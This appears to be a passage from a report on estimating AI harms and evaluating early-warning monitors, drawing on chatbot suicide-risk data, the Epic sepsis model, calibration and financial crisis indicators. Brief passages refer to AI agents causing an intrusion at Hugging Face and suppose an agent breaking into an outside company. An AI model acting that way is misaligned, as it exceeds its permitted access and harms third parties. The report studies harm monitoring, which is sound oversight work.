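The size of the exposure is much less certain. OpenAI warned that its estimates "may change materially", and the share of users it reported covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, a narrower category than seeking support about self-harm. News reports nevertheless commonly multiply that share by the number of users. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* applied it to 800 million users in 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied it to 900 million and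 reported over 1.35 million people a week. The second total is higher only because the user count rose, as nobody had measured the share again.

Extending it to other companies is harder to defend. By May 2026 Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot. Even if it had, the two figures might not measure the same thing, because the industry has not agreed on how to identify suicidal thoughts or on what counts as an appropriate response, as Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit coalition, notes.

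#### Response rates from hard cases

The bad-response rates are the weakest input to the estimate, and the fall in harm per conversation depends entirely on them. They come from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations, which the company chose because they were highly likely to produce bad responses. OpenAI states that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The estimate applies them to ordinary traffic anyway, as ABC7 News did when it reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help "9% of the time", which matches the failure rate in those tests.

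If ordinary conversations went wrong only a tenth as often in both years, there would have been about 240,000 harmful conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, and the trend would be unchanged. This is the constant bias again. It requires that models improve by the same proportion on easy and hard conversations, and data from another developer suggest that they don't. Anthropic tested two of its Claude models on suicide and self-harm at three levels of difficulty:

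| Test | Failures, Opus 4.1 | Failures, Opus 4.5 | New rate as a share of the old |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single messages with clear risk | 2.8% | 1.4% | 0.50 |
| Longer conversations | 44% | 14% | 0.32 |
| Real conversations, often already going wrong | 64% | 9% | 0.14 |

The improvement looks larger on harder tests. If ChatGPT's models behaved similarly, the assumed drop from 60% to 8%, a reduction of 87%, is too large for ordinary conversations. OpenAI reported two smaller reductions in its announcement. Clinicians who compared the October model with GPT-4o, the older default, found 52% fewer undesired answers, though this comparison also used difficult conversations. OpenAI estimated that undesired responses fell by 65% as it rolled out the new model and other safeguards.

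The next table shows the framework's results under these alternatives, with everything else unchanged. The two gentler reductions apply from October 2025, with no improvement before then.

| Assumption | Harm per conversation, 2025 relative to 2024 | Mitigating | Unclassifiable | Escalating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| As published | 0.56 | 59% | 32% | 10% |
| Only ChatGPT improved; other chatbots stayed at 60% | 0.72 | 31% | 57% | 12% |
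| Bad responses fell by 65% | 0.77 | 24% | 65% | 11% |
| Bad responses fell by 52% | 0.81 | 18% | 72% | 10% |

Harm per conversation falls in every row, but Mitigating is the largest category only in the first. One flaw in the model, however, makes Mitigating too low. The model draws the errors in harm and exposure independently, although an error in the number of users would affect both and cancel out. Letting the errors move together, with the same uncertainty factors, raises Mitigating to about 80% in the first row and 37% in the third. If OpenAI's models improved as much as it claims, chatbots probably did become less harmful per conversation. The paper's own label of "medium" confidence is higher than the evidence supports.

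#### What the yearly totals conceal

Mengesha and colleagues write that absolute harm is increasing, and the yearly totals do rise. But their monthly inputs imply that harmful conversations peaked at roughly 650,000 in July 2025 and dropped to about 130,000 by December, close to the level of January 2024. The authors acknowledge that their method cannot detect a spike and reversal within a period. A regulator reading the yearly comparison in early 2026 would have thought the total was still rising, despite the implied fall.

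An average over all users can also hide a group that is getting worse. Most of the high-profile suicide cases involve teenagers, and the paper suggests analyzing teenagers separately, which would be useful now. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen version in August 2026 and found that some protections failed and some had got worse. OpenAI disputes part of this, objecting that parental controls may not have been fully active on the test accounts, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. The test does not measure how often real teenagers encounter these failures, but it is a reason not to assume that an improvement in the default model reaches every group.

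The test has changed as well, which complicates extending the estimate into 2026. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI now reports that its newer models follow its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. That 99% doesn't belong in the same trend as the 91% OpenAI reported in October 2025, because the two figures come from different tests.

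### How a disclosure became thousands of incidents

The framework also uses incident databases to set a lower bound on the harm estimate, since true harm can't be lower than the number of harms on record. For AIID, that number rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

A language model produces these numbers. By default it reads only an entry's title, its description and the names of the parties, then decides whether the entry matches the question and estimates the lowest and highest number of harms involved. Software adds up the estimates. The 12 matching entries for 2025 were the six individual cases, three safety tests and three composite entries, which describe a pattern rather than a single event. One composite entry covers an American Psychological Association warning about Character.AI. The other two, on OpenAI's statement and on harmful chatbot personas, account for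 nearly the whole jump. Judging by the round figures, these two together probably contributed 10,000 to 110,000 harms, and the remaining ten entries 14 to 25.

OpenAI's statement should not have counted as harm under this question. It describes users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts, which is exposure, rather than conversations in which the chatbot responded badly. Counting it also makes the total depend on a company's publishing decisions. If OpenAI had released the figure a year earlier, the jump would have appeared in 2024, and if it had never released the figure, a large part of the jump might not have appeared.

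Mengesha and colleagues note that the floor and the main estimate point in the same direction. That is weak support, because both draw on OpenAI's disclosures. Their procedure also rules out reading a trend when either period has fewer than three matches, and 2024 had two. They compared the language model with human raters, and on chatbot entries the model agreed with the raters at least as well as the raters agreed with one another (average kappa 0.81 against 0.68). But the published comparison covers whether an entry matches, not how many harms it represents.

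The error had little effect on the classification because even 110,025 is far below the main estimate of 4 million. Anyone who charts AIID's harm counts directly should still list composite entries separately and exclude their estimates from the total.

### When someone intends the harm

Two of the paper's other cases, cyberattacks and deepfake investment scams, came out Unclassifiable.

The cyberattack question is how many large financial firms suffer data breaches from AI-enabled attacks. In Verizon's annual data breach reports, breaches at financial firms with 1,000 or more employees fell from 117 to 50 between the two periods, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall may well be noise, because Verizon did not know the firm's size for about 70% of the sector's breaches in both periods, and its contributors change every year. No source recorded which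 breaches involved AI. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks now involve AI.

Exposure was even harder to measure, because it would have to include attacks that failed or that nobody noticed. At the large firms, 87% and then 96% of Verizon's recorded incidents were successful breaches. Attackers are unlikely to succeed that often. Firms probably deal with failed attacks internally and never report them.

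Investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose from about 48,000 to 73,000. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but the FBI's earlier reports had no section on AI, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Whether the complaint rate rose or fell depends on whether exposure means the number of people at risk or the number of attempted scams. About 249 million American adults use the internet, a number that has barely changed, so complaints per person at risk rose by about half. If scammers made four times as many attempts, complaints per attempt fell by more than 60%. Security companies report increases of 300% to 1,300% in various kinds of deepfake attack, but over different periods and for different targets.

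Drivers and chatbot users add to exposure through ordinary use, which usually leaves a record. Attackers, by contrast, hide their attempts, choose their victims and change their methods when a defence works. Automation also lets them make many more attempts with little effort, which inflates the denominator. Suppose a gang sends a million scam messages and defrauds 1,000 people, then uses AI to send ten million and defrauds 3,000. Harm per message has fallen by 70%, which would count as Mitigating, although three times as many people have lost money.

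Mengesha and colleagues argue that the only relevant denominator for the harm of interest is the population actually attacked, and that a count of everyone who could be a target is easy to get but uninformative. They are right when the goal is to judge whether people or filters have become better at resisting scams. A monitor meant to show whether the public is worse off should also report victims per resident, because attackers can't change the number of residents by sending more messages.

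## Scoring alarms by hits, false alarms and lead time

An evaluator scores an early-warning system by comparing its dated alarms with a list of dated events. For example, a hypothetical monitor follows 20 types of AI harm for 25 months, which gives 500 harm-type months. On the first of each month, it can raise an alarm for any of these types. A harm type escalates on the day its verified cases for the month exceed twice their recent average.

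Ten of the 500 harm-type months have an escalation. The monitor raises 40 alarms, 7 of them in months with an escalation, so its sensitivity is 70% (7 of 10) and its precision is 17.5% (7 of 40). The other 33 alarms fall in the 490 months without an escalation, a false-alarm rate of 6.7%.

### Matching alarms to events

Those figures depend on the rules that pair alarms with events. A longer warning window makes more alarms correct by luck. If a type of harm escalates once a year on average, at random times, an alarm on a random day has about an 8% chance of being followed by an escalation within 30 days and a 22% chance within 90 days. A monitor with 25% precision on a 90-day window would therefore be only slightly better than chance. An alarm that never switches off catches every event, so the evaluator should also report how much of the time an alarm is in force. Here, alarms are in force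 8% of the time (40 of 500 months).

Precision is fairer when repeated alarms about a single event count as one episode. Suppose a weekly monitor flags voice-cloning fraud on 1, 8 and 15 June, the fraud escalates on 20 June, and the monitor raises one false alarm about something else. Counting every alarm gives a precision of 75%, while treating the three June alarms as one episode gives 50%. The episode takes the date of its first alarm and should expire when that alarm's window closes. Otherwise, a monitor could be credited with a long lead time because it started flagging early and never stopped. Staff still have to open all four alarms, so the workload figure should count each one.

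The evaluator can also score by event, checking whether any alarm came before it, or by time period, checking whether the monitor was right in each hour or month. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did both with the same alarms in their preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They studied the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 25 or more as an alarm. Their data covered 31,951 hospital stays, 1,049 of them with sepsis.

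| Scoring unit | Precision | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patient: highest score in the 8 hours before sepsis, or in the whole stay if there was none | 14.5% | about 6 |
| Prediction: every hour, did sepsis follow within 8 hours? | 4% | about 24 |

Both figures are correct, but the second is closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience. Scoring by patient uses the date of the sepsis, which nobody on the ward knows in advance, to pick which score to judge. It also drops any false alarm that a sepsis patient set off more than eight hours before the onset. An AI monitor that reruns every night would look better in the same way if its evaluator gave it one verdict per harm type per year.

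### Why a good ROC area can hide mostly false alarms

Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen month with an escalation scored higher than a randomly chosen quiet month. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

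Suppose the invented monitor would have performed like this at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Alarms | Escalations caught | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 12 | 4 | 40% | 1.6% | 33% |
| Middle | 40 | 7 | 70% | 6.7% | 17.5% |
| Loose | 120 | 9 | 90% | 22.7% | 7.5% |

Joining these points with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.89, which many readers would call excellent, although two-thirds of the alarms are false even at the strict threshold. More than four-fifths of the area under the curve lies to the right of the loose threshold, where the monitor would raise more than 111 false alarms to catch at most one further escalation.

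The AUC also does not depend on how rare the event is. With 4,900 quiet months instead of 490 and the same error rates, it would still be 0.89, but the middle threshold would produce 330 false alarms along with the 7 true ones, a precision of 2%.

A precision–recall curve shows this by plotting precision against sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers call recall. Guessing achieves a precision no higher than the share of months with an escalation, here 2%. The middle threshold's precision is almost nine times that, but more than four in five of its alarms are still false. Because the baseline depends on how often the event occurs, two monitors' precision–recall curves are comparable only if both cover the same events and periods.

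#### Work per catch

Reviewers also need time to check alarms. If each alarm takes one reviewer three working days, the middle threshold requires 120 days of review over the 25 months, or about 17 days per escalation caught. The loose threshold adds 80 alarms but only two catches, so each extra catch takes 120 days. The loose threshold's overall average of 40 days per catch understates the review time needed for those two.

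Muting repeated alarms saves reviewers time, but it can suppress an alarm they need. Tuttle and colleagues found that the sepsis model's AUC was 0.86 when scored by patient and 0.62 when scored by prediction. When they simulated muting each patient's alarms for eight hours after the first, the AUC fell to 0.53, close to guessing. They suggest that early false alarms had suppressed later alarms nearer the onset of sepsis. Evaluators should therefore score the alarms that staff receive after any muting.

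#### Delay to detection

Averaging lead times over only the caught events raises a monitor's score when it misses the hard ones. Suppose the seven alarms in the example came 20, 16, 11, 9, 4, 2 and 1 days before the escalations. The median is 9 days, but it falls to 3 days over all ten events if the three misses count as zero. If responders need a week, the monitor gave useful warning of four of the ten escalations.

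The same adjustment matters for the sepsis model. Tuttle and colleagues report a median lead time of two hours, but only for the 650 patients who had an alarm before onset. Counting the lead time for the other 399 as zero lowers the median for all 1,049 patients to less than 45 minutes.

### How little ten events prove

The monitor caught 7 of 10 escalations, so the exact 95% confidence interval for its hit rate is 35% to 93%. It might miss two in three escalations or catch nearly all of them. Seven of its 40 alarms were correct, which gives an interval for precision of about 7% to 33%. Only the false-alarm rate is well measured, at roughly 5% to 9%, because the data include 490 quiet months.

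An evaluator needs about 80 escalations to estimate a sensitivity near 70% to within ten percentage points, which would take almost 17 years at the rate in the example. Tracking more types of harm would shorten the wait, but only if their escalations are separate events. If a single model release makes fraud, harassment and impersonation all escalate in the same month, the three escalations are closer to one independent event than to three, so the true interval is wider than the formula gives.

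Defining the event more broadly, for instance as any rise of 50%, would provide more cases. But sensitivity would then measure how well the monitor predicts moderate rises, which may be easier or harder to foresee than the severe ones people worry about.

### A naive rule to beat

Forty alarms placed at random would catch 0.8 escalations on average, and the probability of their catching seven or more is about one in a million. The monitor is certainly better than chance. Beating random alarms is easy, though, because harms tend to rise for several months in a row, so alarms based only on last month's figure could do it too.

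A better comparison is a rule that raises an alarm whenever last month's count rose. Suppose counts rose in 200 of the 500 harm-type months and 8 of the 10 escalations followed such a rise. The rule's sensitivity is then 80%, higher than the monitor's, and its precision is 4%. These figures are weak evidence of which is better, because the rule raised five times as many alarms as the monitor.

The evaluator should allow the monitor and the rule the same number of alarms. If the rule may raise only 40, it can pick the 40 steepest rises. Say that it catches five escalations, and the monitor catches those five and two more. Even if the two methods were equally good, a single method would account for both extra catches half the time. A monitor can therefore clearly beat chance while there is very little evidence that it beats a one-line rule. If the monitor also costs a team of analysts and a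 large bill for language models, its operator should be able to show an advantage of more than two events.

The naive rule has to run on as-of data, like the monitor.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals have faced this problem with far more data than is available for AI monitors. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model combines data from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100.

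In June 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on more than 38,000 stays at their own hospital. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* summarises the results. The model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time, compared with at least 76% in Epic's information sheet. It raised an alarm in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, so its sensitivity was 33% and its precision about 12%.

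The number of evaluations needed to find one case of sepsis depended heavily on the scoring rule. Healthcare Innovation reports that staff who responded only to a patient's first alarm would have to evaluate 15 patients to find one with sepsis. A correction, *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021), changed that number to 8, which is consistent with a precision of 12%. If staff re-evaluated patients at every alarm, they would need 109 evaluations to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours.

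Staff also already knew about many of the hits. Of the 843 patients the model caught, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, or about one in 38 alarms. Of the patients the model missed, 60% got timely antibiotics because somebody had noticed the problem without its help.

Epic disputed the conclusions. It pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at another health system that associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients, and objected that Michigan's low alarm threshold would produce more false positives. Michigan's threshold was 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommends. The more important disagreement was over what the model should predict. A member of the Michigan team said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that the two sides defined the onset and timing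 of sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, so the model had learned to predict what clinicians already recognised.

#### Counting only what came before the doctors acted

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from that. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital between October 2018 and December 2020, 3,766 of them (4.9%) with sepsis. They took the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. Then they scored the model three times, each time stopping the clock earlier:

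| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row shows what guessing would achieve. Raising alarms for a random 20% of patients would also catch 20% of the sepsis cases, with a precision of about 5%.

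Two things probably caused the drop. Epic's model uses antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score after a doctor had prescribed them, which Kamran and colleagues call label leakage. The model also had less data early in a stay. To separate the two effects, they built a simple baseline model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about clinicians' orders. On predictions made up to the time patients met the sepsis criteria, the baseline scored 0.60 and Epic's model scored 0.62. On predictions made up to the first order, the baseline fell by 0.09 to 0.51, while Epic's model fell by 0.15. Over half of the drop in Epic's score may therefore be because early prediction is hard.

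This evaluation is strict, because a doctor may order a lactate test as a precaution without believing the patient has sepsis, and an alarm could still have helped in such cases. The results also come from a single hospital, and the period covered includes that of the 2021 study, so the two studies are not independent. Even so, the fall from 0.87 to 0.47 removes most of the apparent skill.

#### When the clock should stop

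Lead time should run from the alarm to the event, or to the moment when people who could act already knew, if that came first. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey that gave 153 clinicians written versions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis. An alarm two hours before that formal onset would have come five hours after the average respondent wanted to begin treatment. The respondents were reading selected cases at leisure, so doctors on a busy ward may be slower.

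For AI incidents, the equivalent of a blood-culture order is any action showing that someone had already noticed the problem, such as a developer's rollback, a wave of account suspensions or a warning to customers. In the Hugging Face case, an alarm on 18 July would have come three days before OpenAI named its own agents as the source but two days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The alarm could still have been early for other companies the agents could reach, so evaluators should state whose lead time they are measuring.

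Outsiders often can't see the first step inside a company. In those cases, a lead time based on public dates is a maximum, and it may shrink when the company's records become public.

A problem related to leakage arises when a monitor uses news coverage. It will score a harm as rising once articles about lawsuits and investigations appear, but those articles exist because lawyers and regulators already knew about the harm. The evaluator can rerun the monitor without those articles and count how many of its early hits remain.

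#### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, a different kind of model that each hospital can adjust to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, with both versions running side by side. Sepsis occurred in 7,401 of them. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases:

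| Across the four sites | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUC until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Precision at 60% sensitivity | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The revised version also passed the test its predecessor had failed, with an AUC still between 0.80 and 0.90 when scored only on the period before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In the cases it caught, its median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours, although at one site at least a quarter of those cases had no lead. The paper gives several conflicting ranges for the lead time before sepsis onset, so the lead over clinicians is the safer figure.

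If every score above the threshold counts as an alarm, staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alarms for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

Wong and colleagues also calculated the 60% sensitivity without patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count available. Epic advises against using scores from that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If none of them got a usable warning, the model's sensitivity across all sepsis cases there was about 42%.

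For predictions over 12 hours, the model's AUC at Wong and colleagues' four sites was 0.75 to 0.85, well above the 0.62 that Tuttle and colleagues found over eight hours. Part of the gap probably comes from local adjustment, since Tuttle and colleagues tested the standard version. They also compared patients at the same hour of their stay, so the model's score did not benefit from sepsis being more common soon after arrival. Their hospitals hid the scores from staff, while the alarms at the other four sites were live and may have prompted some of the orders that define a sepsis case in the data.

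A result from one hospital can't safely be applied to another. The Epic sepsis model's threshold for 60% sensitivity was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, in which the original version of the model did worse where sepsis was more common. The same caution applies when an operator extends an AI monitor tested on English-language fraud reports to another language or another harm.

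### Ranking alarms for a few reviewers

Some monitors produce more alarms than the team can read. The Delphi group's health-data system checks up to five million data points a day, and three people review the results. At first the group set conventional alarms on unusual values, which produced tens of thousands of alarms a day, according to Joshi and colleagues. The reviewers gave up on the alarms and went back to browsing the data by hand, guided by intuition and the news. They missed important events, especially in smaller regions.

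The group then dropped the fixed threshold. Its new system scores each data point by how far it departs from what was expected and sorts the data streams by score. Reviewers start at the top and stop when the items no longer seem worth their time. Under the old system, a day with few alarms could mean that little was wrong or that somebody had set the thresholds badly, and reviewers couldn't tell which. With a ranked list, they can judge for themselves whether the top items are a problem.

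In the group's three-month trial, reviewers using the new system recorded 54 times as many events per minute as they had when browsing by hand. They had found one or two events per session by hand, and recorded up to 49 with the system. The full system, with maps, filters and context, was about five times as fast as a bare ranked list, which implies that ranking alone brought a roughly tenfold gain. The group tested these versions one after another, so differences between the periods may account for some of the change.

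Speed is a sensible measure when attention is scarce, but it doesn't show how many real events the reviewers missed. They decided for themselves what counted as an event, and the trial had no independent list of outbreaks. They later corrected none of their records, compared with at least three under the bare list, which is mild evidence that working faster had not made them careless. Auditing items below the point where reviewers usually stop would give an estimate of the misses. The natural measure for the top of the list is precision at k, the share of the first k items that prove real, with k set to the number the team can check in a day.

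Trials in live use are unusual, though. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources on monitoring machine-learning systems after release. This field deals more with matters such as data quality and model errors than with incidents in the world. Of the 78 sources that present a method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report only offline or controlled tests, and nine report an evaluation in live production. For generative AI, most of the evidence comes from outside the academic literature and from vendors' own claims. An operator who publishes dated alarms and missed incidents would therefore provide evidence that few makers of monitoring tools have produced.

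## Calibrating probabilities and setting the alarm threshold

Some early-warning systems attach a probability to each alarm, such as a 20% chance that voice-cloning fraud will escalate next month. These probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that events given a 20% chance happen about one time in five. The AUC does not measure calibration. Halving every probability would leave the AUC unchanged but would mislead anyone deciding whether the risk justifies suspending a product.

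### Reliability tables

To check calibration, the evaluator groups past forecasts by their stated probability and counts the events that followed. Here is an invented monitor's record of 200 forecasts:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events implied | Events observed | Observed frequency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 120 | 6 | 6 | 5% |
| 20% | 60 | 12 | 6 | 10% |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 | 40% |
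| Total | 200 | 30 | 20 | 10% |

The low probabilities are right, but the higher ones are too high. If all the stated probabilities were correct and the forecasts were independent, there would be 20 or fewer events in total only about 2% of the time, so the monitor probably overstates the risk. Single rows are weaker evidence, because even if 60% were the true probability, 20 such forecasts would produce eight or fewer events about 6% of the time. Evaluators should fix the probability groups in advance.

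### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The monitor's Brier score over the 200 forecasts is 0.0865.

The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

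With n forecasts in a row, p for the row's stated probability, f for its observed frequency, r for the base rate (the overall frequency of events) and N for all forecasts, the parts are:

| Part | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---:|
| Reliability (lower is better) | sum of n(p − f)² over the rows, divided by N | 0.0070 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | sum of n(f − r)² over the rows, divided by N | 0.0105 |
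| Uncertainty (the same for every forecaster) | r(1 − r) | 0.0900 |

A system that always forecasts the base rate of 10% is perfectly calibrated, so its reliability term is zero. Its resolution is also zero, because it never separates a dangerous month from a quiet one, and its score is 0.09. Anyone who knows the base rate could produce the same forecasts without a monitor. The monitor's score is only 4% better than this baseline, because its miscalibration cancels two-thirds of its resolution. With corrected probabilities, its score would be 0.0795, which is 12% better than the baseline.

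Raw Brier scores look impressive when events are rare. If 2% of months have an escalation, a system that always predicts 0% gets a score of 0.02, where 0 is perfect. Evaluators should therefore report how much a system's score improves on the score from always predicting the base rate.

### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts the probabilities to fit the record. The logistic method works with log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and fits a straight line:

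new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Changing a moves all the forecasts up or down, and a value of b below 1 shrinks the differences between them. For the 200 forecasts, the best fit is a = −0.87 and b = 0.76, which turns 5%, 20% and 60% into about 4%, 13% and 36%.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher stated probability should never get a lower corrected one. The observed frequencies already rise from row to row, so it returns them unchanged, as 5%, 10% and 40%. If the 20% row had only two events, its frequency would be 3%, which is lower than the 5% row's. The method would then merge the two rows and give both 4.4%.

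The logistic method needs fewer events because it estimates only two numbers. But with 20 events, b could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.4 and 1.1, which is too wide a range to tell whether the monitor exaggerates differences in risk or its probabilities are too high throughout. A hundred events would narrow the range to about 0.17 either side of the estimate. Isotonic regression estimates every step separately. Its 40% step is based on eight events in 20 forecasts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. Estimating that one step to within ten percentage points would take about 90 forecasts and 37 events, so a full isotonic correction may need several hundred events.

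The hypothetical monitor of 20 harm types has ten escalations in 25 months, so it would need almost 21 years to collect a hundred. Whichever calibration method the operator uses, the evaluator should test it on later forecasts, because isotonic regression almost perfectly fits the data used to build it.

### Why calibration drifts

A correction fitted in one period can fail in the next because the base rate has changed. In *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017) used a model of financial crises in 28 countries. In the data used to fit the model, 22% of observations fell within the two years before a crisis, compared with 33% in the test period, which included the approach to the 2008 crisis.

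If the warning signs look the same as before and only the base rate changes, the odds of every forecast change by the same factor:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

When the base rate falls from 10% to 5%, the odds of each forecast should be multiplied by 0.47. A forecast of 40% should then become 24%, and a forecast of 10% should become 5%.

A change in reporting can have a similar effect on the reliability table even if the underlying risk stays the same. Suppose that in certain conditions an AI agent has a 25% chance of breaking into an outside company within a quarter, and 40% of such break-ins become public. A monitor trained on public cases will forecast a probability of about 10%. If a new law raises the public share to 80%, public break-ins will follow 20% of these forecasts, even though the agents are no more dangerous. Recalibrating to 20% gives a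 correct forecast of public cases. But anyone who reads it as a forecast of all break-ins will think the danger has doubled, and the table won't reveal the mistake because it includes only public cases.

### The cost–loss rule

Suppose that a protective action costs C whether or not harm was coming, and that the harm costs L if nobody acts. If the action prevents the whole loss, acting costs C and waiting costs pL on average, where p is the probability of harm. Acting is cheaper when pL is greater than C:

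act when p > C / L

If the action averts only a share e of the loss, the responder pays C and still bears (1 − e)pL on average. Acting is then cheaper when C + (1 − e)pL < pL, which rearranges to:

act when p > C / (eL)

Suppose switching off a feature costs a developer $20,000 and the harm would cost $400,000. The threshold is 20 / 400, or 5%. If switching the feature off would avert only half the loss, the threshold is 10%. If it would avert less than 5% of the loss, switching the feature off is not worthwhile even when harm is certain.

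The rule only works with calibrated probabilities. If the monitor gives 10% when the true figure is 4%, the developer pays 20 to avoid an average loss of 16. It loses 4 per alarm, whereas the stated probability implied a gain of 20. The opposite mistake is more expensive here. If the monitor gives 4% when the true figure is 10%, the developer waits and loses 40 on average when it could have paid 20. A stated 60% that is really 40% doesn't change the decision, because both figures are far above the threshold. An evaluator with few labelled events should therefore check calibration near the threshold first.

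Responders with different costs need different thresholds. Suppose an incident would cause a loss of 400 and either of two actions would reliably prevent it. Having an analyst read the logs costs 1, so it is worth doing once the probability of an incident reaches 0.25%. Withdrawing the whole product costs 100, so it is worth doing only once the probability reaches 25%. Publishing the probability, rather than only an alarm, lets each responder apply their own threshold.

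Estimating L is the hardest part because there is no agreed way to quantify the harm of a suicide or a leaked medical record. The developer usually bears C, while its users bear most of L, so a developer that counts only its own losses will set a higher threshold than its users would want.

### Thresholds in financial early warning

Economists have argued about thresholds since the 1990s. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, in *Leading indicators of currency crises*, proposed watching economic indicators that behave unusually before a crisis. An indicator gives a signal when it passes a threshold, and the signal counts as correct if a currency crisis follows within 24 months. Kaminsky and Reinhart also used this approach in later work on banking crises. They chose each threshold to minimise the noise-to-signal ratio, whose usual form is:

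noise-to-signal ratio = false-alarm rate / sensitivity

Random signals give a ratio of 1, and lower is better.

Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, asked how well three models published before the Asian crisis of 1997 would have predicted it. Two failed to give useful forecasts. The third combined Kaminsky and colleagues' indicators into a probability. Berg and Pattillo fitted it to data up to April 1995 and tested it on 460 later country-months. Their counts at two thresholds yield a small reliability table:

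| Stated probability of a crisis within 24 months | Country-months | Followed by a crisis | Observed frequency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Up to 25% | 377 | 91 | 24% |
| 25% to 50% | 77 | 26 | 34% |
| Above 50% | 6 | 5 | 83% |

The observed frequency rises with the stated probability, but an alarm threshold of 25% would have caught only 31 of the 122 pre-crisis months, and 63% of the alarms would have been false. A threshold of 50% would have caught five, with one false alarm.

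Berg and Pattillo found that the forecasts were statistically better than guessing. But their test treats each month as independent evidence, even though neighbouring months in the same country share nearly the same 24-month window. The sample covers 23 countries for 20 months each, so its 122 pre-crisis months could come from as few as seven countries, several of them hit by the same regional crisis.

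The noise-to-signal ratio falls from 0.61 at the 25% threshold to 0.07 at the 50% threshold, which makes the 50% threshold look far better even though it misses 117 of the 122 pre-crisis months. This is a general weakness of the ratio, which doesn't account for the harm from missing a crisis. Raising the threshold often cuts false alarms proportionally faster than hits, so the ratio keeps improving as alarms become rarer.

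#### Measures that weigh the two errors

Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, added that cost. They give missed events a weight of θ and false alarms a weight of 1 − θ, and compare the result with the better of two policies that need no indicator, never raising an alarm and always raising one:

loss = θ × share of events missed + (1 − θ) × false-alarm rate

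usefulness = min(θ, 1 − θ) − loss

It is hard for a model to beat both never raising an alarm and always raising one. In Berg and Pattillo's data, the alarm at 25% made 143 errors (91 misses and 52 false alarms), while never raising an alarm would have made 122. The model beats both simple policies only if a missed month is considered between about 1.7 and 3.1 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range, never raising an alarm does better, and above it, always raising one does.

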